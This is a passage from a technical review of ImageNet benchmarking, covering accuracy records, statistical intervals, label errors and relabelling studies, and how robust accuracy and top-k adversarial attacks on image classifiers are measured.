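Top-1 accuracy also varies widely among well-known models. *MAPS* (2026), a paper on testing vision models with computer-generated scenes, lists 56.5% for AlexNet, 69.8% for GoogLeNet, 76.1% for ResNet-50 and 84.1% for ConvNeXt-Base. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base are later convolutional networks that many robustness papers use. These are validation scores for ready-made versions from a software library, so the figures for AlexNet and GoogLeNet do not correspond to the competition results above.

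### The best clean scores in late 2026

The highest published top-1 accuracy on unmodified images appears to be 93.6%, from *OmniVec2* (2024). This network learned from images, video, audio, text and 3D data together before further training on ImageNet. The figure is somewhat uncertain because the same paper also gives the network's ImageNet accuracy as 89.3% and does not explain the difference. Its predecessor, *OmniVec* (2024), reports 92.4% and gives the previous record as 91.1%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust models lose, found that the highest entry on the Papers with Code list was CoCa, a 2022 model, at 91.0%. The median entry had 82.6%.

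EVA-02 has the highest top-5 accuracy, at 99.04%. Its parameters are public, so anyone can download the network and check its top-1 and top-5 scores.

More recent papers report records for models trained under specific restrictions. *ViT-5* (2026) describes a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Trained only on the ImageNet-1k training images, it reached 86.0% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for the best earlier transformer of its kind and 85.5% for the best convolutional network. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% for linear probing, in which researchers take a network trained on other data and train only a simple final layer on ImageNet, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

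| Conditions | Model | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any training data, highest published figure | OmniVec2 | 93.6% | not given |
| Any training data, public parameters | EVA-02 | 90.05% | 99.04% |
| Fixed network, new final layer | Xray-Visual | 89.3% | not given |
| ImageNet-1k training images only | ViT-5 | 86.0% | not given |

The best result that uses training data beyond ImageNet is 7.6 points higher than the best result from ImageNet alone. A new training method that reaches 86% with only ImageNet may therefore be a bigger advance than one that reaches 90% with a billion extra photographs.

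### How large a difference has to be

Every score depends partly on which photographs happened to be in the test set. Russakovsky and colleagues measured this effect with the bootstrap. They drew 100,000 images at random from the 100,000 test images, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some came up several times and others not at all. They computed the error on this new sample and repeated the procedure at least 20,000 times. They then dropped the most extreme errors at both ends, leaving an interval that contained 99.9% of the results.

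GoogLeNet had an error of 6.66%, with an interval from 6.40% to 6.92%. The interval for the runner-up, VGG, ran from 7.05% to 7.60%. The two intervals do not overlap, so GoogLeNet's win is very unlikely to be due to chance. The next two teams had errors of 8.06% and 8.11%, and their intervals overlap almost completely, so their order could easily have been different with other photographs.

The standard-deviation formula used earlier for validation scores gives nearly the same answer without any resampling. With a true accuracy of $p$ and $n$ randomly chosen images, the measured accuracy lies about 95% of the time within

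$$\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the true one. The table applies it to a model with 80% accuracy and to one with 50%, where the interval is widest.

| Images | Interval at 80% | Interval at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | ±0.35 points | ±0.44 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.1 points | ±1.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | ±3.1 points |

Recht and colleagues report such intervals with their scores. Their best model scored 82.9% on the 50,000 validation images, with an interval from 82.5% to 83.2%. On a new test set of 10,000 images, the interval was twice as wide. The smaller sizes in the table matter most for robustness research, because strong attacks take far more computation than ordinary classification and researchers often run them on only part of the validation set. With 1,000 images, a one-point lead is by itself very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

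The difference in accuracy between two models tested on the same images can be reliable even if their confidence intervals overlap. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect this difference. If $b$ of the $n$ images are classified correctly only by the first model and $c$ only by the second, the difference is $(b-c)/n$. Its standard error (its typical random variation) is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$.

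Suppose that, among 50,000 images, the first model alone is right on 2,600 ($b$) and the second alone is right on 2,400 ($c$). The first model leads by 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.14 points and a 95% interval of about ±0.28 points. The lead is probably real, even though the models' separate intervals of ±0.35 points would overlap. With the same proportions on 1,000 images, the interval would be about ±2 points, too wide to show which model is better.

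In the human study, for example, the first annotator was right on 72 images that GoogLeNet got wrong, and wrong on 46 that GoogLeNet got right. The organisers treated the two error rates as if they came from separate samples and found a difference of about two standard errors (one-sided p = 0.022). Because both worked on the same images, the calculation above applies, and it gives a difference of about 2.4 standard errors. The evidence for the annotator's advantage is therefore a little stronger than the organisers reported, but it still comes from only one person.

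None of these intervals covers differences in how researchers run the test, and those can be larger.

### Resizing and cropping

A common way to prepare an image for a 224-pixel network is to shrink it until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cut a 224 by 224 square from the centre. A typical photograph of 500 by 400 pixels becomes 320 by 256, and the square keeps about 61% of the picture. If the shorter side is shrunk to 224 pixels instead, the square keeps 80%, so it may include an object near the edge that the first method cuts off.

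Some researchers cut several squares from each image and average the results. *Dilated Residual Networks* (2017) compares one central crop with ten crops per image. For one of its networks, using ten crops reduced top-1 error from 22.94% to 21.20% and top-5 error from 6.57% to 5.60%. The top-1 gain of 1.74 points is about five times the sampling error of ±0.35 points. Using ten crops leaves the network unchanged but takes ten times as much computation per image.

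Larger input images also tend to raise accuracy because they preserve fine detail. The release notes on the PyPI page for timm (*PyTorch Image Models*) list two versions of one small network, one for 512-pixel images with a top-1 accuracy of 82.58% and one for 640-pixel images with 83.13%. ViT-5 reached its 86.0% with 384-pixel images. The GitHub instructions for reproducing EVA-02's scores specify both the input size, 448 pixels for the large network, and the fraction of the image to keep when cropping. Input size also matters for robustness because an attacker can change four times as many numbers in a 448-pixel image as in a 224-pixel one.

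*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, a survey of the field, notes that published ImageNet results differ in their models, evaluation methods and accuracy metrics. A gap of half a percentage point between two papers may come from any of these. The safest way to compare two models is to run both in the same software, each at the input size it was designed for.

### Errors on images with a single object

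The organisers introduced top-5 scoring for images with several objects, but they applied it to every image, so a model can also get credit after a wrong first guess when the image contains only one object. Suppose a model can narrow a photograph of one dog down to five similar breeds but cannot tell which of them is correct. If it ranks the five at random, its top-1 accuracy on such photographs is 20%, but its top-5 accuracy is 100%, the same as for a model that recognises every breed.

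Tsipras and colleagues tested how often the original justification for top-5 accuracy applies. They studied "top-5 corrections", the images on which the label is among the model's first five answers but is not the first. These images account for the difference between top-5 and top-1 accuracy. They used crowd workers' answers to check whether the model's first answer and the label named two different objects that were both in the picture. For the more recent models in their study, this was true of only about 20% of the corrections.

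The network above with 22.94% top-1 error has a top-5 accuracy 16.4 points higher than its top-1 accuracy. If the 20% figure also held for this network, only about 3.3 of those points would come from naming another object in the picture.

Tsipras and colleagues also found that top-5 accuracy on images with several objects is markedly higher than top-1 accuracy on images with one object. If top-5 scoring only made up for the presence of several objects, the two should be about equal. They conclude that top-5 accuracy may overstate how well models perform.

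Top-1 accuracy has the opposite fault of marking some correct answers wrong. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes a photograph of an ox, a barn and a fence whose only label is "ox", so a model that answers "barn" gets no credit. In that study, missing labels of this kind account for up to 60% of top-1 errors, depending on the model, and the share tends to rise as models get better. This figure is consistent with the 20% because the two studies count different things. The 60% is a share of all top-1 errors and includes any answer that a later, fuller set of labels accepts, while the 20% is a share of top-5 corrections alone and counts only cases with two distinct objects.

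Missing labels explained a smaller share of errors for animals and plants than for man-made objects, so the case for allowing extra answers is weaker for dog breeds than for crowded desks. It still has some force for dog breeds because some pairs of similar classes are mixed up in the data. The number five is also arbitrary, since it is too generous for a photograph of one dog and too strict for a desk with objects from a dozen classes. Multi-label scoring, which accepts any class in the picture, addresses the organisers' original problem more directly, but someone first has to identify what each picture contains.

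## Wrong labels and images with several right answers

The organisers, Russakovsky and colleagues, spot-checked 1,500 test images from the 2012 benchmark and found 5 wrong labels, or 0.3%. Volkov and colleagues, who relabelled the validation images in 2026, put the share of wrong labels much higher, at about 12%. According to their new labels, called ReImageNet, 33.3% of the images show more than one of the 1,000 classes, and 3.8% show none of them.

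The gap is too large to be due to chance. The test and validation sets were drawn at random from the same collection, so at an error rate of 12% the organisers should have found about 180 wrong labels.

### Why the two checks disagree

People who check a label start with the label and ask whether it fits the picture, so many wrong labels pass. For example, the label "passenger car" on a picture of a school bus seems acceptable to anyone who doesn't know that "school bus" is also a class.

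ReImageNet's annotators drew a box around every object from the 1,000 classes that stood out at first sight, roughly what a person notices within five seconds, and named its class. The original label counts as wrong if no box has its class or an equivalent one. A label can therefore count as wrong even when its object is in the image, if the object is easy to overlook.

The organisers took their class definitions from WordNet, whereas ReImageNet's annotators first looked through the pictures in a class and then wrote a definition to fit them. In WordNet, "ear, spike, capitulum" refers to spikes of grain, but most pictures in the class show corn, so the annotators redefined it. They preferred renaming a class to discarding its images, which keeps the number of wrong labels down. With the WordNet definitions, the share of wrong labels would probably be above 12%.

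Volkov and colleagues used seven trained annotators instead of a large crowd, and gave them related classes together, in 97 groups with a median of seven classes. Beside each picture, the annotators saw the 20 classes that OpenCLIP ranked highest, with example photographs. An annotator who compares a snake with photographs of similar snakes can catch a mistake that they would miss when answering a yes-or-no question.

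The table compares the original labels with the new ones.

| Classes in the picture | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One, the same as the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One, different from the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several, all different from the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| None of the 1,000 | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows make up the 12%. Top-1 accuracy treats each image as having one class, which its label names, but this is true of only 57% of the images.

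### The faults, with examples

Some labels are wrong. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) includes an image labelled "quill" that shows a feather boa.

A more common fault is a label that names only one of several objects, and not always the main one. One wedding photograph is labelled "picket fence", although the fence is in the background and the groom, bow tie and gown in front of it are also ImageNet classes. Tsipras and colleagues asked people to pick the main object in 2,156 images with several objects. For 650 of these images, most people chose something other than the original label. In ReImageNet, about half of the images with several labels have exactly two, and 970 images have six or more.

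Overlapping classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook", cause further labelling problems. "Maillot", a swimsuit, appears twice in the class list, and every "agaric" is also a "mushroom". Classes can also overlap without either containing the other. For example, "cardigan" and "wool" are both correct labels for a woollen cardigan.

Species labels are the hardest to correct. Non-experts can hardly tell a Saharan horned viper from a sidewinder, and Volkov and colleagues corrected one label from the first to the second by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reports an estimate by bird experts at Cornell University that at least 4% of the bird images have the wrong species. Dog labels seem better because many came from descriptions the owners wrote on Flickr, though nobody can reliably name the breed of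 a mongrel from a picture.

### Multi-label accuracy

To define multi-label accuracy, let $L_i$ be the set of classes accepted for image $i$, and $c_{i1}$ the model's first answer. Then

$$\text{multi-label accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c_{i1} \in L_i]$$

For the photograph of a strawberry and an apple, either "strawberry" or "apple" counts as right. Unlike top-5 accuracy, this measure allows the model only one guess.

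In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues measured multi-label accuracy on about 40,000 images, half of them from the validation set. Three of the researchers spent three months judging all 182,597 different top-1 predictions that 72 models had made on these images. They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the validation images. For the typical model, multi-label accuracy was 8.9 percentage points higher than top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than top-5 accuracy.

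Shankar and colleagues also tested five members of their own team, who had trained at length with a 400-page guide to the classes. On 1,000 validation images they scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, compared with 95.5% for the best network. The best person scored above 99% on the 590 classes of objects, where the best network scored 95%. People made most of their errors on animals, especially dog breeds.

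Published multi-label scores follow different rules. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* leaves out problematic images, counts unclear answers as correct, and averages over classes instead of images. Volkov and colleagues leave out images that show none of the 1,000 classes, but the same group's earlier study, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), counts any answer on such images as correct.

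Measured accuracy depends even more on whether the original label still counts as correct. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, rescored the best of 103 models on a selection of difficult ImageNet images. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points when Guo accepted ReImageNet's classes as well as the original label, but by 1.0 point when Guo accepted only ReImageNet's classes.

### Corrections from 2020 to 2022

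Beyer and colleagues produced the most widely used earlier correction, the Reassessed Labels or ReaL, in four steps:

1. They gathered possible labels from 19 models, then kept six models that together suggested 97% of the labels that five experts had given to 256 trial images.
2. If all six models agreed with the original label, they kept it. This settled 25,111 images with no new human check.
3. For the other 24,889 images, five crowd workers each saw up to eight possible labels side by side and answered yes, no or maybe to each.
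4. They combined the answers with a statistical method that estimates how often each worker errs. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth vote.

The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The other 3,163 images received no label, and ReaL scores exclude them. An error in the original labels remains after step 2 if all six models repeat it.

The original labels are only 90.02% correct when measured against these new labels. Two networks scored higher in 2020, at 90.55% and 90.54%. When such a network disagreed with the original label and exactly one of them was right, the network was right more often.

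Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a network to choose which images people should check. They used its predicted probabilities to estimate how often images of one class carry the label of another, and flagged the 5,440 images whose labels looked least likely. Five crowd workers then judged each image. Fewer than three of the five accepted the original label for 2,916 images, or 5.83% of the validation set.

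That is a lower limit, because the workers saw only flagged images. When experts reviewed a sample of the rest, they found faults in 16%, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. But more than half of the faults in that sample were images that fit both the original label and another one. Without such images, the experts' figures imply that about 9% of all labels are wrong, close to ReImageNet's 12%.

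Vasudevan and colleagues took a network with 89.5% top-1 accuracy and reviewed all 676 mistakes it made according to Shankar and colleagues' labels. A panel of five discussed each disputed case. To judge one answer of "taxi", they identified the city from a bridge in the background and looked up what its taxis look like. They dismissed 298 of the 676 mistakes, or 44%, because the network's answer was acceptable or because the image or its label was faulty. The network's multi-label accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%.

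About 40% of the 378 real mistakes would be obvious to a person who knew the classes, such as calling dough a jigsaw puzzle. Even so, this network scored 97.8% and a second one scored 98.6%, while the best person from the 2020 study scored 97.4% on the same 1,000 images.

For all of these corrections, people mainly reviewed answers that existing models had suggested, so a better model may lose credit for a correct answer that nobody has reviewed. Of the 676 mistakes, 221 were answers that no earlier model had given, and the panel threw out 140 of those.

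### Scores under the 2026 labels

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 images that show at least one of the 1,000 classes. The table lists eight.

| Model | Type | Original labels | ReImageNet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | multimodal language model | 69.48% | 74.87% | +5.39 |
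| SigLIP 2 giant | matches images to text | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
| DINOv3 | compares with labelled training images | 86.49% | 87.69% | +1.20 |
| EfficientNetV2 | supervised | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | supervised | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 |
| EVA-02 | supervised | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

A multimodal language model accepts images and text and answers in free text, so scoring it as a classifier requires matching its answer to one of the 1,000 classes. Volkov and colleagues let the models answer freely, then used a text encoder, which converts phrases into lists of numbers, to find the class name closest in meaning. Supervised models learn from ImageNet's labels and always answer with one of the classes. DINOv3 learned its image features without labels, but its answers here came from the labels of the most similar training images.

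The method of converting a model's text answers into classes can affect its score as much as the labels do. Kisel and colleagues tested an older model, GPT-4o, on 625 of the classes with the original labels. It scored 70.9% when it answered freely and 75.4% when the prompt listed all 1,000 classes. The score rose to 76.4% when software also converted answers outside the list to the nearest class. Their corrected labels added another 6.0 points. Some earlier studies gave models only a handful of options, which makes the task much easier and inflates the scores.

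On these 625 classes, PaliGemma 2, a small multimodal model, gained 10.8 points from the new labels, while EVA-02 lost 0.1. Part of PaliGemma's gain comes from the scoring rule, which counted any answer as correct for the 4.3% of images that showed no valid class. This rule did not contribute to the later gains of 5 to 6 points.

### Have supervised models learned the labelling habits?

EVA-02 gained less than GPT-5.4 from the new labels, and its smaller number of original errors explains only a little of the gap. The new labels removed about a fifth of GPT-5.4's errors but less than a hundredth of EVA-02's. A simple explanation is that EVA-02 had learned to give the original labels even when they were wrong, so it lost about as much credit from the corrections as it gained.

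The published scores can be used to check this. In 4,150 images, the original label is wrong but another of the 1,000 classes is present. EVA-02 gave a valid answer on about 1,400 of them. Since its total barely changed, it must have given the wrong original label on at least 1,370 others. On the 1,886 images that show none of the classes, its scores imply that it gave the original label about 75% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-5.4.

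Some of these answers are reasonable. A model with no "kayak" class may well label a kayak "canoe", which is also the original label. But the same pattern appears across many networks. In Guo's study, the typical classifier gave the original label for nearly half of the images whose original label is wrong according to ReImageNet.

Supervised models also seem to learn which of several objects the label will name. Beyer and colleagues calculated the accuracy of an imaginary model that recognises every object in an image and picks one at random. For "desktop computer", whose pictures nearly always include a monitor or a keyboard, this model would score 29.9%, while a strong network of the time scored 71.1%. They attribute the difference to biases in the labelling. Prominence may explain some of it, because a model could do better than chance by naming the largest object, but it can't explain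 all of it, since the label often doesn't name the main object.

The ImageNet training set contains copies of 797 validation images under different labels. Vasudevan and colleagues removed these copies and retrained a ResNet-50, and its top-1 accuracy on the 797 validation images rose from 26.9% to 40.2%. The original network had learned the labels on the training copies. Its multi-label accuracy on the same images was 80.1%, which shows that many of those labels were acceptable too.

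Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 networks on 1,428 images whose labels they could correct, and found that using the corrected labels almost reversed the order. ResNet-18 rose from last place to first, and NASNet fell from first to 29th. The team suggests that larger networks fit the labelling errors more closely. However, a ResNet-50 had flagged the images and proposed the corrections, which favours networks that make similar predictions and so weakens this evidence.

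The evidence strongly suggests that supervised models have learned some of the patterns in how the dataset was labelled. They could have learned these without seeing the validation labels, because similar searches and votes produced the training labels and left the same patterns in both sets.

To reach the highest top-1 scores, a classifier must sometimes predict a class that isn't in the picture. By ReImageNet's labels, 4,150 images show at least one of the 1,000 classes but not the one in their original label. A classifier that always predicted a class in the picture when there was one would be marked wrong on all of these images, so its top-1 accuracy could be at most 91.7%. If OmniVec2's reported accuracy of 93.6% is right, the model predicted an absent class on at least 950 of these images.

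### Limits of the new labels

ReImageNet's labels may also contain errors. None of its seven annotators was an expert at telling similar species apart, and they relied on websites such as iNaturalist to identify them. All had a European background, which may have affected their labels for unfamiliar classes such as "abaya", a robe worn in parts of the Muslim world. A mistake in a shared class definition would affect every image of that class.

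The annotators saw predictions from OpenCLIP, which may have influenced them, so the labels could slightly favour models that work in a similar way, such as SigLIP 2. But without stronger help, the annotators missed some answers. Kisel and colleagues had them recheck images on which GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, without saying which answer came from which source. In about half of cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

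Volkov and colleagues are therefore reviewing the images a second time, with suggestions from multimodal language models. They expect only minor changes. These models cannot yet do the review alone. Guo had two more recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, look for wrong labels in a random sample of validation images. Both models flagged 47% of the labels that are wrong according to ReImageNet, but about a third of the flags they agreed on were mistaken by the same standard.

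The share of images with several labels depends heavily on how thoroughly people look. ReImageNet's annotators at first tried to label every visible object, but stopped because the results depended on each person's patience in labeling tiny objects. In ReImageNet, 33.3% of images have several labels, compared with 14.9% in ReaL.

Guo also compared the two sets of labels image by image. Excluding uncertain cases, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL, but the two agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images. These figures imply that about 6% of the labels are wrong by both standards and about 20% by at least one. Even 6% is 20 times the organisers' estimate. ReImageNet covers only the validation images, so it gives no error rate for the training set. Test sets derived from ImageNet inherit many of the same faults.

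### What top-5 accuracy repairs

Top-5 accuracy makes up for many missing labels and for pairs such as "laptop" and "notebook", though it is too lenient on pictures of a single object. It does not correct for wrong labels. EVA-02's top-5 accuracy of 99.04% means that it missed the original label on only about 480 images, while ReImageNet lists more than 6,000 of these labels as wrong. The model therefore included the wrong label in its five answers for at least 92% of those 6,000 images and was marked correct each time, so a model that listed only what was in the picture would score lower.

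Multi-label accuracy is the better fix, but it checks only one answer per image. A model that identifies the desk but none of the objects on it gets full credit. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) instead takes as many of the model's top answers as the image has valid labels, such as three for an image with three labels, and counts how many are right. The 315 models tested differed widely in how well they ranked all the valid labels at the top.

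### Small differences between models

Rankings of similar models mostly stay the same when the labels change. Northcutt and colleagues found that the order of their 34 networks was largely unchanged on the whole corrected validation set, and Shankar and colleagues found that top-1 and multi-label accuracy were almost perfectly correlated.

The size of a model's lead is less dependable. One extra point of top-1 accuracy corresponded to 0.86 extra points of ReaL accuracy among the weaker half of the models that Beyer and colleagues compared, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. The top two single networks in the comparison, NoisyStudent and BiT-L, were 0.83 points apart on the original labels but 0.01 apart on ReaL.

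Relabelling can change the ranking of models trained in different ways. EfficientNetV2 leads SigLIP 2 giant by 0.33 points on the original labels but trails it by 0.76 on ReImageNet's new labels. DINOv3 leads an older version of SigLIP by 1.62 points on the original labels but trails it by 0.17 on the new ones. The 1.62-point lead is several times the sampling error on 50,000 images, so testing on more photographs labelled in the same way would not have revealed the problem.

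When two supervised networks have had similar training, a one-point lead on the original labels is still reasonable evidence that one is better. Between a supervised network and a language model, even a five-point lead may be due more to the labels than to better object recognition, so comparing them requires corrected labels.

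## How accuracy under attack is measured on ImageNet

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right whatever an attacker does within the perturbation budget. For $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and a classifier $f$ that returns its top class,

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i]$$

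where $x_i+\delta$ has to be a valid image. The minimum is 1 only if every permitted change δ leaves the answer correct, and a single harmful change makes it 0. With ε = 0 the formula gives clean accuracy. Raising ε can only lower the result, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows.

There are too many allowed changes to an image to test them all. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, each of the 150,528 numbers in an image can take up to nine values, so the number of possible images can have more than 143,000 digits. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public ranking of defended models, that computing exact accuracy under attack is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays practical as the networks grow.

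Researchers therefore rely on attacks, which give only an upper bound on a model's true accuracy under attack, and a weak attack can leave that bound far too high. Suppose a model is robust on 20 of 100 images, and a weak attack finds changes that cause errors on only 30 of the other 80. The measured accuracy is 70%, more than three times the true figure of 20%.

Researchers who run several attacks should count an image as robustly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. If two attacks each fool a model on 50 of 100 images, with 20 images in common, together they fool it on 80. Robust accuracy is then at most 20%, even though each attack alone gives 50% and averaging the two results also gives 50%. Croce and colleagues list such averaging among the flaws of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

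Some attacks search for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image, instead of staying within a fixed budget. The best known is C&W, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Accuracy at a budget ε can be calculated from its results as the share of images for which the attack needed a change larger than ε. Images that the model already got wrong count as needing no change.

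### Top-5 robust accuracy

For top-5 robust accuracy, the label only has to stay among the five highest-scoring classes, $T_5$:

$$\text{top-5 robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}[y_i \in T_5(x_i+\delta)]$$

Under top-5 accuracy, an image counts as wrong only if the attacker makes five other classes score higher than the label. The table gives made-up logits for six classes on a photograph of a German shepherd. The other 994 classes all score lower.

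| Class | Unaltered | After an ordinary attack | After a top-5 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| German shepherd (label) | 9.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Malinois | 7.5 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| Doberman | 6.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Dingo | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Timber wolf | 5.6 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Norwegian elkhound | 5.2 | 5.1 | 6.2 |

The ordinary attack only has to close the 1.5 gap between the top two classes. This makes "malinois" the top answer and leaves the label second, so the image counts as wrong for top-1 but right for top-5. The top-5 attack has to close five gaps, the largest 3.8, to push the label down to sixth. If the top-5 attack would succeed within the budget but a researcher runs only the ordinary one, the reported top-5 accuracy is too high.

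In *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, Zhang and Wu (2019) measured how far ordinary attacks lower the correct label in a model's ranking of classes, using an undefended ResNet-50 and 1,000 images that it classified correctly.

| Attack | Success rate | Label still in the top five | Average rank of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, short search | 99.9% | 50.5% | 20.4 |
| C&W, long search | 100% | 87.0% | 2.6 |
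| FGSM | 80.7% | 37.8% | 44.2 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 100% | 6.7% | 306.5 |

Under the long C&W search, the network's top-1 accuracy is 0% and its top-5 accuracy is 87%. The correct label ranks higher after the longer search than after the shorter one because the longer search finds smaller changes to the image, which put the wrong class only just ahead. PGD keeps increasing the loss after the prediction has changed, and it used a much larger budget here, so the table can't be used to rank the attacks.

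DeepFool, another attack that looks for the smallest change, is a more extreme case. In tests on handwritten digits in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020), it always changed the first answer but never pushed the original class out of the top two.

### Attacks built for the top five

Tursynbek and colleagues adapted the DeepFool attack to the top-5 task. DeepFool treats the boundary between the original class and its nearest rival as a flat surface and moves the image straight towards it, which may take the image further from other boundaries. Their version, kFool, finds the nearest $k$ boundaries, adds up the directions towards them with equal weight, and moves the image along the sum. It repeats this until the original class is no longer in the top $k$. On ImageNet, kFool pushed the original class out of a ResNet-18's top five for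 99.8% of images. The changes were about two and a half times as large as those DeepFool needed to alter the top-1 prediction, but still only 0.6% of the image's ℓ2 norm.

Researchers have also computed single patterns that disrupt the classification of most photographs. One pattern per network was added to 40,000 validation images, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. This removed the original class from the top three predictions for 67% to 86% of images, depending on the network.

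Zhang and Wu set a harder task, the ordered top-$k$ attack, in which the attacker names $k$ wrong classes and must make them the model's top $k$ predictions in a given order. Their method sets a target probability for each of the 1,000 classes, with the chosen classes highest, then alters the image until the model's output is close to those targets. With five random target classes and a short search against ResNet-50, their method succeeded on 80.7% of images, while a version of C&W extended to this task succeeded on 29.3%. With about 33 times as many steps, both succeeded on every image, so 29.3% was a large underestimate of how vulnerable the network was.

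After the long search, the average ℓ2 distance was 1.35 for five ordered targets and 0.47 for a single target, so controlling the top five predictions required a change almost three times as large as controlling only the first.

*QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) uses the fact that a network's last layer is linear. At each step it computes the smallest change to that layer's inputs that would produce the required order, which can be done exactly and efficiently, and then adjusts the pixels to bring the inputs closer to that solution. With five ordered targets and a short search, it succeeded on 99.5% of images against an undefended ResNet-50 and 75.3% against an undefended ViT-B, a vision transformer. Zhang and Wu's method succeeded on 45.8% against ViT-B. With 20 ordered targets, *QuadAttacK* still succeeded on 25% of images against ResNet-50 and 60% against ViT-B. An attack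 on top-5 accuracy only needs to rank any five classes above the label, in any order, so a failed ordered attack is weak evidence that the label is safe.

An attacker can change the loss to push the correct label down the ranking without choosing which class replaces it. The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy mainly raises the scores of wrong classes that already score well. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) subtracted from this loss the average cross-entropy over all classes, so that the gradient lowers the correct label's score and raises all the others equally. Against an undefended ResNet-50, 20 steps with the ordinary loss moved the correct label to rank 753 on average. With the new loss, it ranked last, at 1,000, on every image.

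When the same altered images were tested on a different network, DenseNet-121, the two losses changed the first answer almost equally often, on 75.4% and 75.8% of images. But the average rank of the label was 34 with the ordinary loss and 72 with the new one, a difference that top-1 accuracy doesn't measure. *GSBA$^K$* (2025) extends top-$k$ attacks to attackers who see only the model's output probabilities.

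Few evaluations of defences use attacks that try to push the correct class out of the top five. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reports that its defence kept 27.9% top-1 and 55.4% top-5 accuracy, but each attack it used tried only to put one chosen class first. The top-5 figure could therefore be too high even if the top-1 figure were exact. Proofs avoid this problem by giving a lower bound on accuracy. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) reports a certified top-5 accuracy of 62.8% for ℓ2 changes smaller than 0.5.

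### Targeted or untargeted attacks

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) called untargeted attacks uninteresting when they only make a model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore also targeted the class to which the model gave the lowest probability, which might make it label a dog as an aeroplane. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made the same point with a German shepherd and a Doberman, and used random target classes for their ImageNet attacks.

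Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied 289,244 cases in which an image altered to fool one network also fooled another. In about 71% of them, the second network's wrong answer was among its top five predictions for the unaltered photograph. When the photograph showed a dog, wolf or other canine, the wrong answer was another canine 84.6% of the time. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the other 999 classes, only 13% would be canines.

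These figures come from images transferred between networks. An attacker with full access to an undefended network can reach dissimilar classes almost as easily as similar ones. After a long search, Zhang and Wu's attack needed an average ℓ2 distance of 0.46 to reach the classes most similar in meaning to the label and 0.49 to reach the least similar.

The choice between targeted and untargeted attacks matters more for defended models, where it depends on what the researcher wants to show. Athalye and colleagues regard targeted attacks as better evidence that an attack is strong, because reaching one particular class is harder than reaching any wrong class. For the same reason, they add, untargeted attacks are harder to defend against. Kannan and colleagues cited the first point to justify reporting only targeted attacks on their defence, which made the test easier for the defence.

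A targeted test can miss many of a model's weaknesses. Suppose an attacker could make the model label a photograph as any of five similar breeds, but not as any of the other 994 wrong classes. An attack with a random target would pick one of those five only 0.5% of the time. Some of the other attempts may change the label by accident, but this isn't guaranteed.

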